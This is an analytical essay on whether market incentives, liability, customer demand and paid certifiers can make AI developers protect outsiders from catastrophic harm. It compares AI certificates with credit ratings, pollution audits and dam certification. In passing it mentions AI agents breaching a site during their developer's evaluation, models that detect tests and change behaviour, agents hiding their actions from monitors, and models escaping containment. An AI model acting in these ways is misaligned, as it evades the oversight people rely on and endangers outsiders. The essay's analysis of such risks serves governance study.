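Even victims who win in court may wait years to be paid. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a payment due ten years after an accident counts for less than 40% of its face value when the company decides how careful to be. For the manager making the decision, it may count for almost nothing. Trout quotes the scholar John Downer, who observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and answer to quarterly earnings reports, which makes it hard to hold anyone to account for preventing very rare accidents. Weil notes that after some disasters the legal system might not function at all.

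Weil's partial answer is to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He wants courts to award punitive damages in near-miss cases, set high enough that the developer bears the cost of the risk it ran. If an incident had a 1-in-100 chance of turning into the $1,000 billion catastrophe, the damages would be $10 billion, which is within the means of even the developer with $20 billion in assets. But a court would have to estimate the expected harm from a disaster that didn't happen, and someone would first have to discover the near miss and sue over it.

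### What competition does to the calculation

The example so far has one developer with no rivals, and rivals change both sides of it. Suppose the safeguard also requires a month of extra testing, and the delay costs the developer $100 million in sales to a faster competitor. The safeguard now costs the developer $150 million a year. The cost to society has hardly risen, because the customers bought a model from the competitor instead.

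Askell and colleagues describe how this can spread. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which improves its chance of being first and worsens everyone else's, so the others cut theirs to catch up. They may all finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous systems than any of them wanted. The process could in theory continue until winning is barely worth it. They explain that drug companies don't compete this way because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the losses from failure, which limits how far they will cut safety.

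Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has described feeling this pressure. Friedman quotes him saying that he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Similarly, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a study that asked 272 experts to judge AI risks, one participant expected market forces to push companies into releasing models even when they understood internally that outsized harm was probable. Both are opinions, but Musk makes such decisions himself.

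Competition encourages some kinds of safety work. Trout's example is reducing hallucination, where language models present invented claims as fact. Hallucination annoys customers and keeps AI out of high-stakes work, so a company that solved it would win business, and developers surely spend heavily on it. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no comparable advantage. Customers can't see the benefit, which may come long after the company needs its next round of investment, if it comes at all.

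Two features of safety research weaken the incentive further. First, the cost comes up front and doesn't depend on the number of customers, so a $50 million programme costs 50 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $2 per customer for one with 25 million. As more rivals divide the market, each has less reason to pay. Second, the results are easy to copy. Friedman notes that once a developer releases a tool for keeping models under control, competitors can use it or work out how it was made, so the developer that paid for it gains little advantage over them. In the example, if five developers each cut their yearly risk by one in a thousand with the same technique, society gains about $5 billion a year, but the company that invented it still counts only its own $21 million.

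The evidence that this happens in practice is suggestive but somewhat thin. Trout points to press reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on controlling future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased AI, and Trout infers that rare catastrophes are the neglected part. A change of wording is weak evidence for that, and the survey didn't measure spending on safety.

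The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues, cites early commercial airlines, which had thin margins and sometimes cut corners on safety to keep fares low. They did this even though the passengers at risk were their own customers. The 2025 edition also notes that nobody had directly studied how competition affects safety spending in AI. For pollution, which mostly harms outsiders, Trout reports one study in which companies in more concentrated industries invested more in control, but also later work that contradicts this. The theory also assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They add that a smaller advantage would weaken the race.

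### But customers are members of the public too

A catastrophe costing $1 trillion would harm many of the developer's own customers, so why wouldn't they pay to prevent it?

Suppose the loss falls on a billion people, at $1,000 each, and 100 million of them are customers. Cutting the yearly risk by one in a thousand is worth $1 to each customer. The safeguard costs 50 cents per customer. If all 100 million paid, each would come out 50 cents ahead.

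But each customer decides alone. Her 50 cents pays for one hundred-millionth of the safeguard and lowers her own expected loss by about a millionth of a cent. If everyone else pays and she doesn't, she gets the same protection for nothing. If nobody else pays, her money achieves nothing that she would notice. Buying a heater is different, because the person who chooses an uncertified one uses it in her own bedroom. So B in the formula should include only the losses that a customer can avoid by choosing a safer supplier. Losses she would suffer as a member of the public belong in H, with everyone else's. Askell and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that a harm that also strikes a company's customers is not wholly external to the company, but may still get too little weight.

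Very large buyers are an exception because a single contract with one can matter to the developer. A government is the obvious example, since it is also accountable to the outsiders.

Generosity is a harder problem for the argument than self-interest. A buyer who cares about all billion potential victims compares her 50 cents with her share of the whole benefit, about $10, rather than with a millionth of a cent, so the 50 cents seems worth paying. The shoppers who paid more for Fair Trade French roast show that such people exist. To make up the missing $29 million in the original example, customers as a group would need to value a stranger's dollar at only about 3 cents. The Fair Trade programme handed out $103 million in premiums in 2012, more than three times the missing amount.

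The $103 million would not pay for much more than that. It is about a tenth of what society should be willing to spend to cut the risk by one in a thousand, and the race to release models raises the cost of safeguards. Buyers would also have to believe in an improvement that none of them could ever observe. Still, the arithmetic does not rule out customers paying for a cheap safeguard on behalf of strangers.

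### But a catastrophe would ruin the developer too

An AI company's owners can lose more than a court can take. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt company's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Those profits may account for most of an AI company's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, when it was losing billions of dollars a year. Cutting the yearly chance of losing $300 billion by 0.1 percentage points is worth $300 million, six times the cost of the safeguard. So fear of ruin could persuade a valuable developer to buy the safeguard, even if a court could reach only $20 billion.

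That figure replaces the liability term rather than adding to it, because the owners can lose the company only once. It is also capped, since they lose $300 billion whether the catastrophe costs outsiders $1,000 billion or $16,000 billion. They would therefore still turn down a $400 million safeguard whose total benefit to society was more than twice its price. For a developer worth $10 billion, this incentive is only $10 million a year, less than the safeguard costs.

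The owners must also expect the catastrophe to be what ruins them. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company whose likeliest route to bankruptcy is a lawsuit may take even more care than is efficient. One whose likeliest route is poor profits takes less care than a merely judgment-proof company would, because each dollar spent on precaution brings the likelier kind of failure closer. Trout thinks many AI start-ups are in the second position. They spend their investors' money quickly, and if they stall they may have to close or sell to owners with more appetite for speed. For their managers, falling behind is a danger this year, while the catastrophe may never come. (They may also fear a rival's disaster that damages the whole industry, but each company has a reason to leave the cost of preventing that to the others.)

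The heads of the leading companies may not think in terms of ordinary bankruptcy. Trout notes that several of them describe the race to artificial general intelligence as deciding the future of humanity. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy and largely favours market-driven governance, argues in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* that a developer that believes its next system will change the world may not feel bound by later lawsuits, because it expects the world to be different by then. He accepts that such situations make up a small share of plausible futures, but suspects that many of the ways AI could go badly wrong are concentrated in them.

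## Does the safety that AI customers pay for also protect everyone else?

The safeguard in the example so far only makes a catastrophe less likely, but real safeguards usually do more. A developer that monitors its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending payments or writing and running code) may stop a disastrous attack on a stranger once in many years. The same monitoring will catch everyday mistakes, such as refunding the wrong person. Customers will pay to avoid those mistakes, and the monitoring they pay for also protects the stranger at no charge.

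This is the strongest case for the market, because it doesn't need generous customers. Let V be the yearly amount that customers will pay for a safeguard's everyday benefits. The developer then has a reason to buy the safeguard if it costs less than

V + d × B + d × min(H, A)

a year. The last two terms came to $21 million in the original example, against a cost of $50 million, so V has to cover the missing $29 million. A developer with 1,000 large business clients would collect that much if each valued the everyday benefits at $29,000 a year, which isn't a lot for a bank whose agents handle money.

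But customers stop paying for more safety once everyday errors are rare. Suppose basic monitoring costs $50 million, is worth $60 million to customers and cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.001. The developer buys it. More thorough monitoring that could catch an agent hiding what it is doing would cost another $50 million and cut the chance by another 0.001, but would prevent only $1 million of everyday errors. The developer's incentive to upgrade is $22 million, less than the cost, so it doesn't, although society would gain about $1 billion a year. Customers' demand for safety therefore protects outsiders too, but only by funding the basic version.

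### Agents, stolen models and containment

The overlap is probably widest for agents that businesses already use. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), certifies and insures agents. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, recommends that a bank give each agent its own identity and only the access its task needs. The bank would also log the agent's actions, and its staff would be able to pause the agent and would test that the pause works. Narrow access limits the damage an agent can do to the bank's accounts and to anybody else's. In Trout's example of a coding agent that brings down a widely used platform, such limits could spare both the firm that bought the agent and the people locked out.

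Theft of a model is different because the customer has little to lose from it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Developers still have a selfish reason to guard the weights, since a competitor who has them has the developer's main product. But a foreign intelligence service that never sells the model might cost the developer few sales, while it could do outsiders a great deal of harm. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, says that keeping weights from states is also much harder than keeping them from hacker groups.

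The containment that customers pay for and the containment that protects outsiders use similar techniques, but often in different places. A bank wants an off switch for the agents on its own systems. A developer testing a new model needs similar tools, such as restricted access and activity logs, but on its own computers, where no customer's money is at stake. The agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in their developer's own evaluation. Methods that a developer has built for customers are cheap to reuse internally, so customers' money helps a little, but it can't make the developer use them.

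### When a stranger can sue the customer

A business that uses AI may have to pay for harm the AI does to other people. If a lender's agent leaks applicants' records, the applicants can sue the lender, so the lender has a reason to want a careful agent. In the formula, lawsuits like this move part of the outsiders' loss H into the customers' loss B.

According to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025), some AI vendors have resorted to keeping up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses. The vendors evidently believed that business buyers would otherwise hesitate. Indemnities also return the cost of harm to the vendors, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

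The indemnity has two weaknesses as protection for outsiders. For a very large loss, the vendor's incentive is again capped at A. And a customer who expects the vendor to pay has less reason to ask how safe the product is. More basically, an outsider can sue a customer only if the customer's own use of the AI caused the damage, so there is no customer to sue when a model escapes during testing.

Tomei and colleagues also offer a formula for what an AI project is worth to a company that dislikes risk:

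RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the average return the company expects, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes that variation. Suppose a project's expected return is $10 million a year, σ is $8 million and λ is 0.5, so the project is worth 10 − 0.5 × 8 = $6 million. If a trustworthy certificate convinced the company that σ was only $4 million, the value would rise to $8 million, so the company would pay up to $2 million for that assurance.

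The project might also carry a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 million and strangers $1 trillion. If the disaster is unrelated to the project's ordinary ups and downs, eliminating that risk adds only about $32,500 to the project's value, roughly a sixtieth of what the company would pay for a more predictable product. The strangers' loss doesn't affect this figure, because E(X) includes only the company's own returns unless somebody deliberately adds other people's losses. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

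### How much do buyers and investors care?

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. It also cites Bain and IBM surveys suggesting that firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by large businesses.

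Investors claim to care as well. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, also cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. They said such companies avoid costly incidents and earn customers' trust. But only 27% felt they had in-house expertise in responsible AI, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors can't pay more for shares in careful companies if they can't tell which companies are careful.

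These answers call for the same caution as the coffee survey, whose respondents promised far more than shoppers spent. None of the surveys measured what anyone paid for a safer AI system. Believing that responsible companies make more money is also different from being willing to accept lower returns to protect strangers. Investors have the same limited financial interest in preventing a trillion-dollar catastrophe as the owners discussed earlier.

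Companies' actions are somewhat more informative, though they point both ways. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division even though it sells largely to businesses, the customers most likely to mind. On the other hand, vendors pay assessors to examine their products and then advertise the results, which they wouldn't do unless they expected customers to notice. KPMG announced in August 2026 that it was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an AI product certified under AIUC's standard. The finance-software company BlackLine made a similar announcement in November, describing itself as the first in its niche, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

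The best evidence that business buyers can enforce a voluntary standard comes from data security. No law made SOC 2, an auditing standard for how securely service companies handle their clients' data, compulsory. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, large buyers began to demand an independent security report before choosing a vendor, and the demand then spread through supply chains.

SOC 2 audits even protect some outsiders. A hospital's patients don't choose the cloud company that stores their records, but they benefit when the hospital requires that company to be audited, which it does partly because it would be held responsible for a leak. This protection depends on the patients' relationship with the hospital, and a random victim of an escaped AI model has no such relationship with the model's buyer.

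### What AI certificates test

If customers' demand protected outsiders from catastrophes, the certificates that customers ask for should test for them. There are three worth examining in detail.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors check that the organisation has suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling risk, and a certificate usually lasts three years, with an audit each year. The organisation must consider effects on individuals and on society, so outsiders do come into it. But it largely judges for itself which risks are acceptable, and auditors do not run a set battery of tests on its models. Papakonstantinou and colleagues scored ten governance instruments and rated ISO/IEC 42001 strong on independent assurance and on coverage of a system's whole life. They gave it the lowest rating for sending buyers a recognisable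 signal. (The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, favours certification, so it has some interest in finding the existing instruments incomplete.)

AIUC-1, launched in 2025, examines the AI system more directly. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, and covers the agent as a business will use it, including its tools, permissions and human supervisors. In AIUC's example, an agent might send an unauthorised refund. The vendor shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools and that the system limits the number or size of transactions. It also supplies records of every tool use. An assessor then tries to make the agent take actions or open data outside its authority.

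KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 tests on its product, covering risks such as invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, was certified after tests built on real incidents, and that assessors test an agent's behaviour at least every quarter. That is frequent for certification, since the fishery in the first section had only one audit a year.

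The standard's sixth area, Society, concerns catastrophic harm. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two controls there, which require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against the use of its AI for cyberattacks and for catastrophic misuse. AIUC-1 therefore addresses some harm to outsiders, but these controls cover people who misuse a product, not a model that acts against its developer's wishes. The words "or document" presumably let a vendor that builds on another company's model rely on a written account of that company's guardrails.

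Most of the people who shape the AIUC-1 standard are potential buyers. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit against it, describes a consortium of more than 60 security chiefs and other security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. They know a great deal about how an AI agent could harm their own firms, and their job is to prevent it.

In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' body behind SOC 2, began to offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assessments together. They call this the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). "Business risk" is accurate, since the SOC 2 examination covers the company's controls over data and AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agents. The AICPA has also proposed new SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January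 2027 (O'Bannon 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What assessors examine** | How the organisation manages AI | An agent as deployed, with its tools and permissions | Controls over clients' data |
| **How often** | Usually every three years, with yearly audits | Yearly audit, with tests at least every quarter | Usually yearly |
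| **Who asks for it** | Business customers who want evidence of good governance | Business customers who buy agents | Large companies choosing a vendor |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Only through the organisation's own risk process | Guardrails against misuse of the product | No |
| **Loss of control** | Only through the organisation's own risk process | Unauthorised actions by the deployed agent | No |
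| **Models used only inside the developer** | If the developer includes them | Only if the developer puts one forward | No, beyond the security of systems that hold clients' data |

Other schemes mostly follow the same pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, keeps a public registry of providers' security credentials that business buyers can consult. Since June 2026, providers that hold AIUC-1 have been able to add it to their entries (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). This makes the certificate easier to find but does not widen what it tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues rated only one of the ten instruments strong as a signal to the market: the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark for the people who use a digital service.

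A developer could therefore run dangerous experiments internally and still sell products that pass certification. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't show whether a particular deployment is under control. Likewise, evidence that a refund agent is well controlled doesn't show what the same model could do elsewhere, or what its successor is doing in a laboratory. Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers may mistake findings on a narrow scope for a wider endorsement. She has a commercial interest in better-defined assessments, but her warning also applies to her own firm's certificates.

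### What developers promise without customers asking

Developers do address the missing subjects in documents they write themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared leading developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that each used capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or copying itself without permission. Developers promise tighter security for a model's weights and stronger restrictions on its use as it approaches a threshold. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) lists loss of control among its main risks and applies to models that the company develops or uses as well as those it sells.

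The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI addresses the same concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue developing or releasing it. They must also protect the model until they publish or retire it. In the US, leading developers accepted a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies.

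These commitments suggest that developers will do something for outsiders even when customers don't pay for it, whether from conscience, fear of regulation or fear of a disaster. But a business customer has no particular reason to demand proof that a developer keeps its promise to test an unreleased model, and none of the three certificates would provide that proof.

### Where the market works and where it stops

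Trout reaches nearly opposite conclusions about customers and outsiders because their positions are so different. He concludes that customers and courts already press sellers to prevent small product accidents, which leaves outside intervention less to correct. He still thinks competition handles these accidents imperfectly. In the economic models he reviews, companies may spend too much on safety when rival products are close substitutes, because they are trying to win each other's customers. They spend too little when customers have few alternatives or can't see how safe a product is. The evidence on real products is also mixed, and stricter liability sometimes makes little difference.

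Certificates can help with the visibility problem, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, considers this one of the things insurers do well. He attributes the boom in AI insurance start-ups such as AIUC to a "trust gap" between young vendors and wary business clients. But insurers don't want to cover catastrophes, and he reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the far smaller lawsuits they face. Trout's company sells certificates, so he might have been expected to claim more for them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also treats catastrophic losses that strike many insured firms at once as more than the private market can absorb.

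Papakonstantinou and colleagues are less satisfied with the everyday market. They think a company that pays for a safety team is like the coffee plantation that pays its pickers properly, because buyers can't see the difference and won't pay extra for it. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that admits its system's weaknesses gives competitors and potential plaintiffs something to use against it, and can avoid this by keeping quiet. They want independent certificates with several tiers, the higher ones requiring evidence that a system benefits the people it affects.

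They say perhaps the most practical objection to their proposal is that certification "may not change behavior if buyers do not care enough". Many purchases depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. In response, they propose building certificates into the places where people make decisions, such as purchasing rules, investors' checks, insurance prices and regulation.

That answer is reasonable for buyers who care about safety but are too busy to look into it, though it doesn't help much when the buyer has nothing at stake. Investors' checks and companies' purchasing rules will reflect what those investors and companies could lose, so a certificate built into them will end up testing for those losses. Only governments, and insurers who must pay outsiders' claims, have a reason of their own to ask for more. The proposed evidence of benefit has a similar gap because it comes from systems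 in use, so it can't cover a model that has never left the laboratory.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also report that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. This is a bigger problem for rare catastrophes than for everyday errors. If a customer-service agent does well in the test and badly afterwards, complaints will reveal the difference within weeks. But a model that would do something catastrophic only in unusual circumstances could pass the same kind of test every quarter without causing any complaints in between.

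### Which precautions only outsiders need

Most kinds of precaution include some measures that customers will pay for or that developers will fund out of commercial interest, and others that benefit almost only outsiders.

| Precaution | Part with a commercial reward | Part that mainly outsiders need |
|---|---|---|
| **Control of agents** | Narrow access, activity logs and an off switch on the customer's systems | Monitoring able to catch rare or deliberately hidden behaviour |
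| **Security of model weights** | Protection from competitors and ordinary criminals | Protection from a determined state |
| **Guardrails against misuse** | Preventing scandals and lawsuits over a customer's own product | Refusing a paying user who wants help to attack a stranger |
| **Containment** | Keeping deployed agents within their authority | Keeping models in testing or internal use from escaping |
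| **Tests for dangerous capabilities** | Very little | Nearly all of it, including a delay if the results are bad |

Customers may dislike some of the precautions in the right-hand column. A legitimate security researcher is annoyed when a model refuses to discuss an attack, and a business waiting for a better model loses money if the developer delays it for more tests. More demand from these customers could therefore make outsiders less safe, unless someone else who can refuse the product insists on the precautions.

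## Does it matter that developers choose and pay their certifiers?

Even an incorruptible certifier would not fully protect outsiders, because customers would still pay little for strangers' safety. Real certifiers depend on the firms they examine for income, which is a further weakness. Under this developer-pays model, the firm being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. The Maine lobster fishery hired its own certifier, and AI vendors that advertise certificates do much the same.

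Underwriters Laboratories has relied on manufacturers' fees for decades and still tests heaters seriously, so fees alone can't make a certifier lenient. Rigor seems to depend on whether anyone would punish a lenient certifier.

### What leniency costs an assessor

Suppose an assessor earns $10 million a year from one client, and its whole business, which depends on its reputation, is worth $200 million. If the assessor finds a serious fault and refuses the certificate, it will probably lose the client.

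An assessor would be reckless to pass a faulty product if its client makes heaters. Faulty heaters start fires within months, investigators trace the fires to the heaters, and shoppers stop trusting the assessor's mark. If leniency brings a 30% chance each year of a ruinous scandal that would cost the assessor $200 million, it costs the assessor an average of $60 million a year, six times its $10 million fee.

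If the client is instead an AI developer whose weak containment adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, leniency costs the assessor about $2 million a year on average, while the fee is still $10 million. Even the $2 million assumes that the catastrophe would ruin the assessor. A business that uses the developer's model for its accounts has lost nothing from a lenient report on containment, and may have gotten the model sooner.

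When buyers themselves are the likely victims, they police certifiers without meaning to, but nobody in the market has a reason to do so when the victims are outsiders.

### How shopping lowers the standard

Standards can fall even when assessors are honest. Suppose each assessor independently has a one in five chance of wrongly passing an unsafe developer. If the developer must accept the first verdict, it has a 20% chance of passing. If it can quietly consult three assessors and publish only the best result, the chance rises to 49%, and with five it is 67%. A firm might learn its likely verdict before committing to anything through a confidential trial assessment, like those of the Marine Stewardship Council.

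Developers can also learn which assessors are strict. They hire the more lenient ones, so the strict ones lose income and must relax their standards, shrink or leave the market. Weil expects competition among AI verifiers, which is supposed to improve them, to make them laxer in this way.

Certifiers face more pressure to please their clients when they have few of them. A laboratory with thousands of manufacturers as clients loses little income if one leaves. An assessor that specialises in the most advanced AI might have three clients, and an honest refusal could cost it a third of its income.

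### Credit ratings

Rating agencies, which grade bonds by the risk of default, originally sold their grades to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two largest agencies, which switched at different times. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower grades than Moody's did. After Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, its grades rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only where the conflict of interest was strongest, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or were of poorer quality.

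The consequences were much larger once the agencies began to grade securities built from home loans. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It eventually downgraded 83% of those it had graded triple-A in 2006. Some of this was honest error, since the agencies' models assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 packages of debt and found that one leading agency often made adjustments beyond its own model to enlarge the triple-A portion. The packages with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

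Weil compares AI verifiers with credit rating agencies, and that comparison raises a problem for his explanation of why Underwriters Laboratories works. The investors who relied on the ratings also lost money on them, so they had good reason to punish a lax agency. But many couldn't judge the securities themselves, and rules often required them to hold highly rated assets, so they wanted high ratings as much as the issuers did. Potential victims must also be able to detect bad work in time to act on it. The outsiders an AI catastrophe would harm can neither see the assessor's work nor take business away from it, so they are worse placed than the investors were.

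### An experiment on smokestacks in Gujarat

The clearest evidence comes from pollution, which harms neighbours who usually buy nothing from the factory. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants. They left about half under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, they changed the auditor's position in four ways:

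- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians visited some of the same plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution (soot and dust), while the technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just under the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, which suggests that the rules made the difference rather than the auditors' character.

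The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants normally differ from each other), mostly because the worst polluters improved. Truthful reports mattered to the plants because a regulator that could shut a plant down would read them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the pay for accuracy. The bigger difficulty in applying it to AI is that nobody can measure a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe the way a technician can take a second reading from the same chimney a week later. A second assessor could still repeat many narrower tests, such as checking whether a model can break out of its test environment or whether the activity logs are complete.

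### A seal for websites and a certificate for a dam

TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified and uncertified sites using safety data from a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, and the gap remained among complex commercial sites alone. Edelman's explanation is that the seal was easy to get and dubious sites had the most to gain from reassuring people.

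Here too, the people relying on the seal were the ones at risk, but a visitor who later received spam would seldom have known which site to blame, let alone which certifier. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times, and the company settled. Yet Edelman also found that a rival seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and was some evidence that a site was trustworthy. Websites paid for that seal too, so the developer-pays model leaves an assessor some room to be better than its competitors.

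The collapse of a dam in Brazil is closer to the catastrophes that worry Weil. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. Brazilian rules required regular declarations that such dams were stable, and the mine's owner, Vale, hired the firms that issued the declarations. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable twice in 2018. Its engineers had calculated a safety margin of about 9% over the load, although experts convened by Vale had recommended a margin of 30%.

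Prosecutors said that Vale turned to TÜV SÜD after another consultancy, Tractebel, declined to endorse the dam's safety figures. Investigators also found a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer doubted that the dam would pass one of the tests and expected Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. In 2020, prosecutors charged Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 people. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility.

Most of the dead worked at the mine, and others lived nearby or were staying at an inn. The steelmakers that bought the ore were in no danger from the dam and had little reason to ask who had certified it. The state had required the certification that failed, but left it largely to the firm being examined. One disaster can't show how often hired certifiers give in, since nobody investigates the dams that stay up, but the Gujarat figures suggest that giving in may be common.

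Assessors do sometimes rule against their clients. MRAG Americas did so with the lobster fishery, but only after a court judgment it could hardly have ignored.

### The case for licensed verifiers

The best-developed alternative keeps private assessors but gives the government the power to put them out of business. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, calls it regulatory markets. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of biological risk, and licenses several independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs compete to find good ways of checking whether developers achieve those outcomes. Dean Ball argues for a version he calls private governance, which he compares to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned that version into model legislation.

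In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argue that governments lack the technical knowledge, much of it secret, to turn "make AI safe" into workable tests, and that they act more slowly than developers release models. Private verifiers can fill that gap. But companies lack the standing to decide how much risk everybody else should bear, and only a government can make that decision. Hadfield and Freedman criticize unaided self-regulation as strongly as Weil does. They call it a fundamental conflict of interest and warn that it can weaken support for binding rules by giving an appearance of accountability.

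Supporters of independent verification organisations (IVOs) rely on licensing to guard against leniency. Developers submit to tests that the IVOs design and run, and the state can withdraw an IVO's licence if its plan proves misleading, if it loses its independence, or if technology makes its methods outdated. Fathom also argues against fixed rules, which it expects to fall behind the science, and stresses that the state can revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice.

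In the earlier example, an assessor with a $10 million client and a $200 million business should refuse to be lenient if the state has more than a 5% chance each year of catching it and revoking its licence. The 1% chance that a catastrophe would expose it is too low to deter it. But the state doesn't need to catch every bad assessment, and an occasional good inspection might be enough.

Hadfield and Freedman point to precedents, including the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency. FINRA shows that a private regulator can be funded by the industry it regulates. But a brokerage that dislikes FINRA usually can't hire a more lenient competitor, and in Weil's account the harm comes from being able to do so. FINRA is therefore better evidence for licensed private oversight than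 for letting developers choose among rival verifiers.

### Can the state police the verifiers?

Weil thinks licensing verifiers only moves the problem, because a public body can revoke a licence fairly only if it can second-guess technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful firms. He argues that a government that could reliably set up such a body would have much less reason to hand the work to private verifiers.

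This is a strong objection to any regulator that would wait for results, because a clean record is as weak a sign of safety for a regulator as it is for a customer. If a lax IVO certified five developers, each with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 60% chance of no catastrophe in ten years.

Weil's dilemma is weaker if checking a sample of someone's work takes less expertise than doing all of it. The Gujarat technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements without having to inspect every plant or write a better audit manual. The auditors knew that their measurements might be checked. A small public team could likewise order a second IVO to rerun some of the first one's tests and ask for an explanation if the results differed.

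That works best for tests with clear answers. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on how the key risks might arise. If two IVOs disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer under unusual conditions, a regulator must work out whether one was lenient or the question was hard. Weil's objection holds for those judgments, and assessing the worst risks probably depends on many of them.

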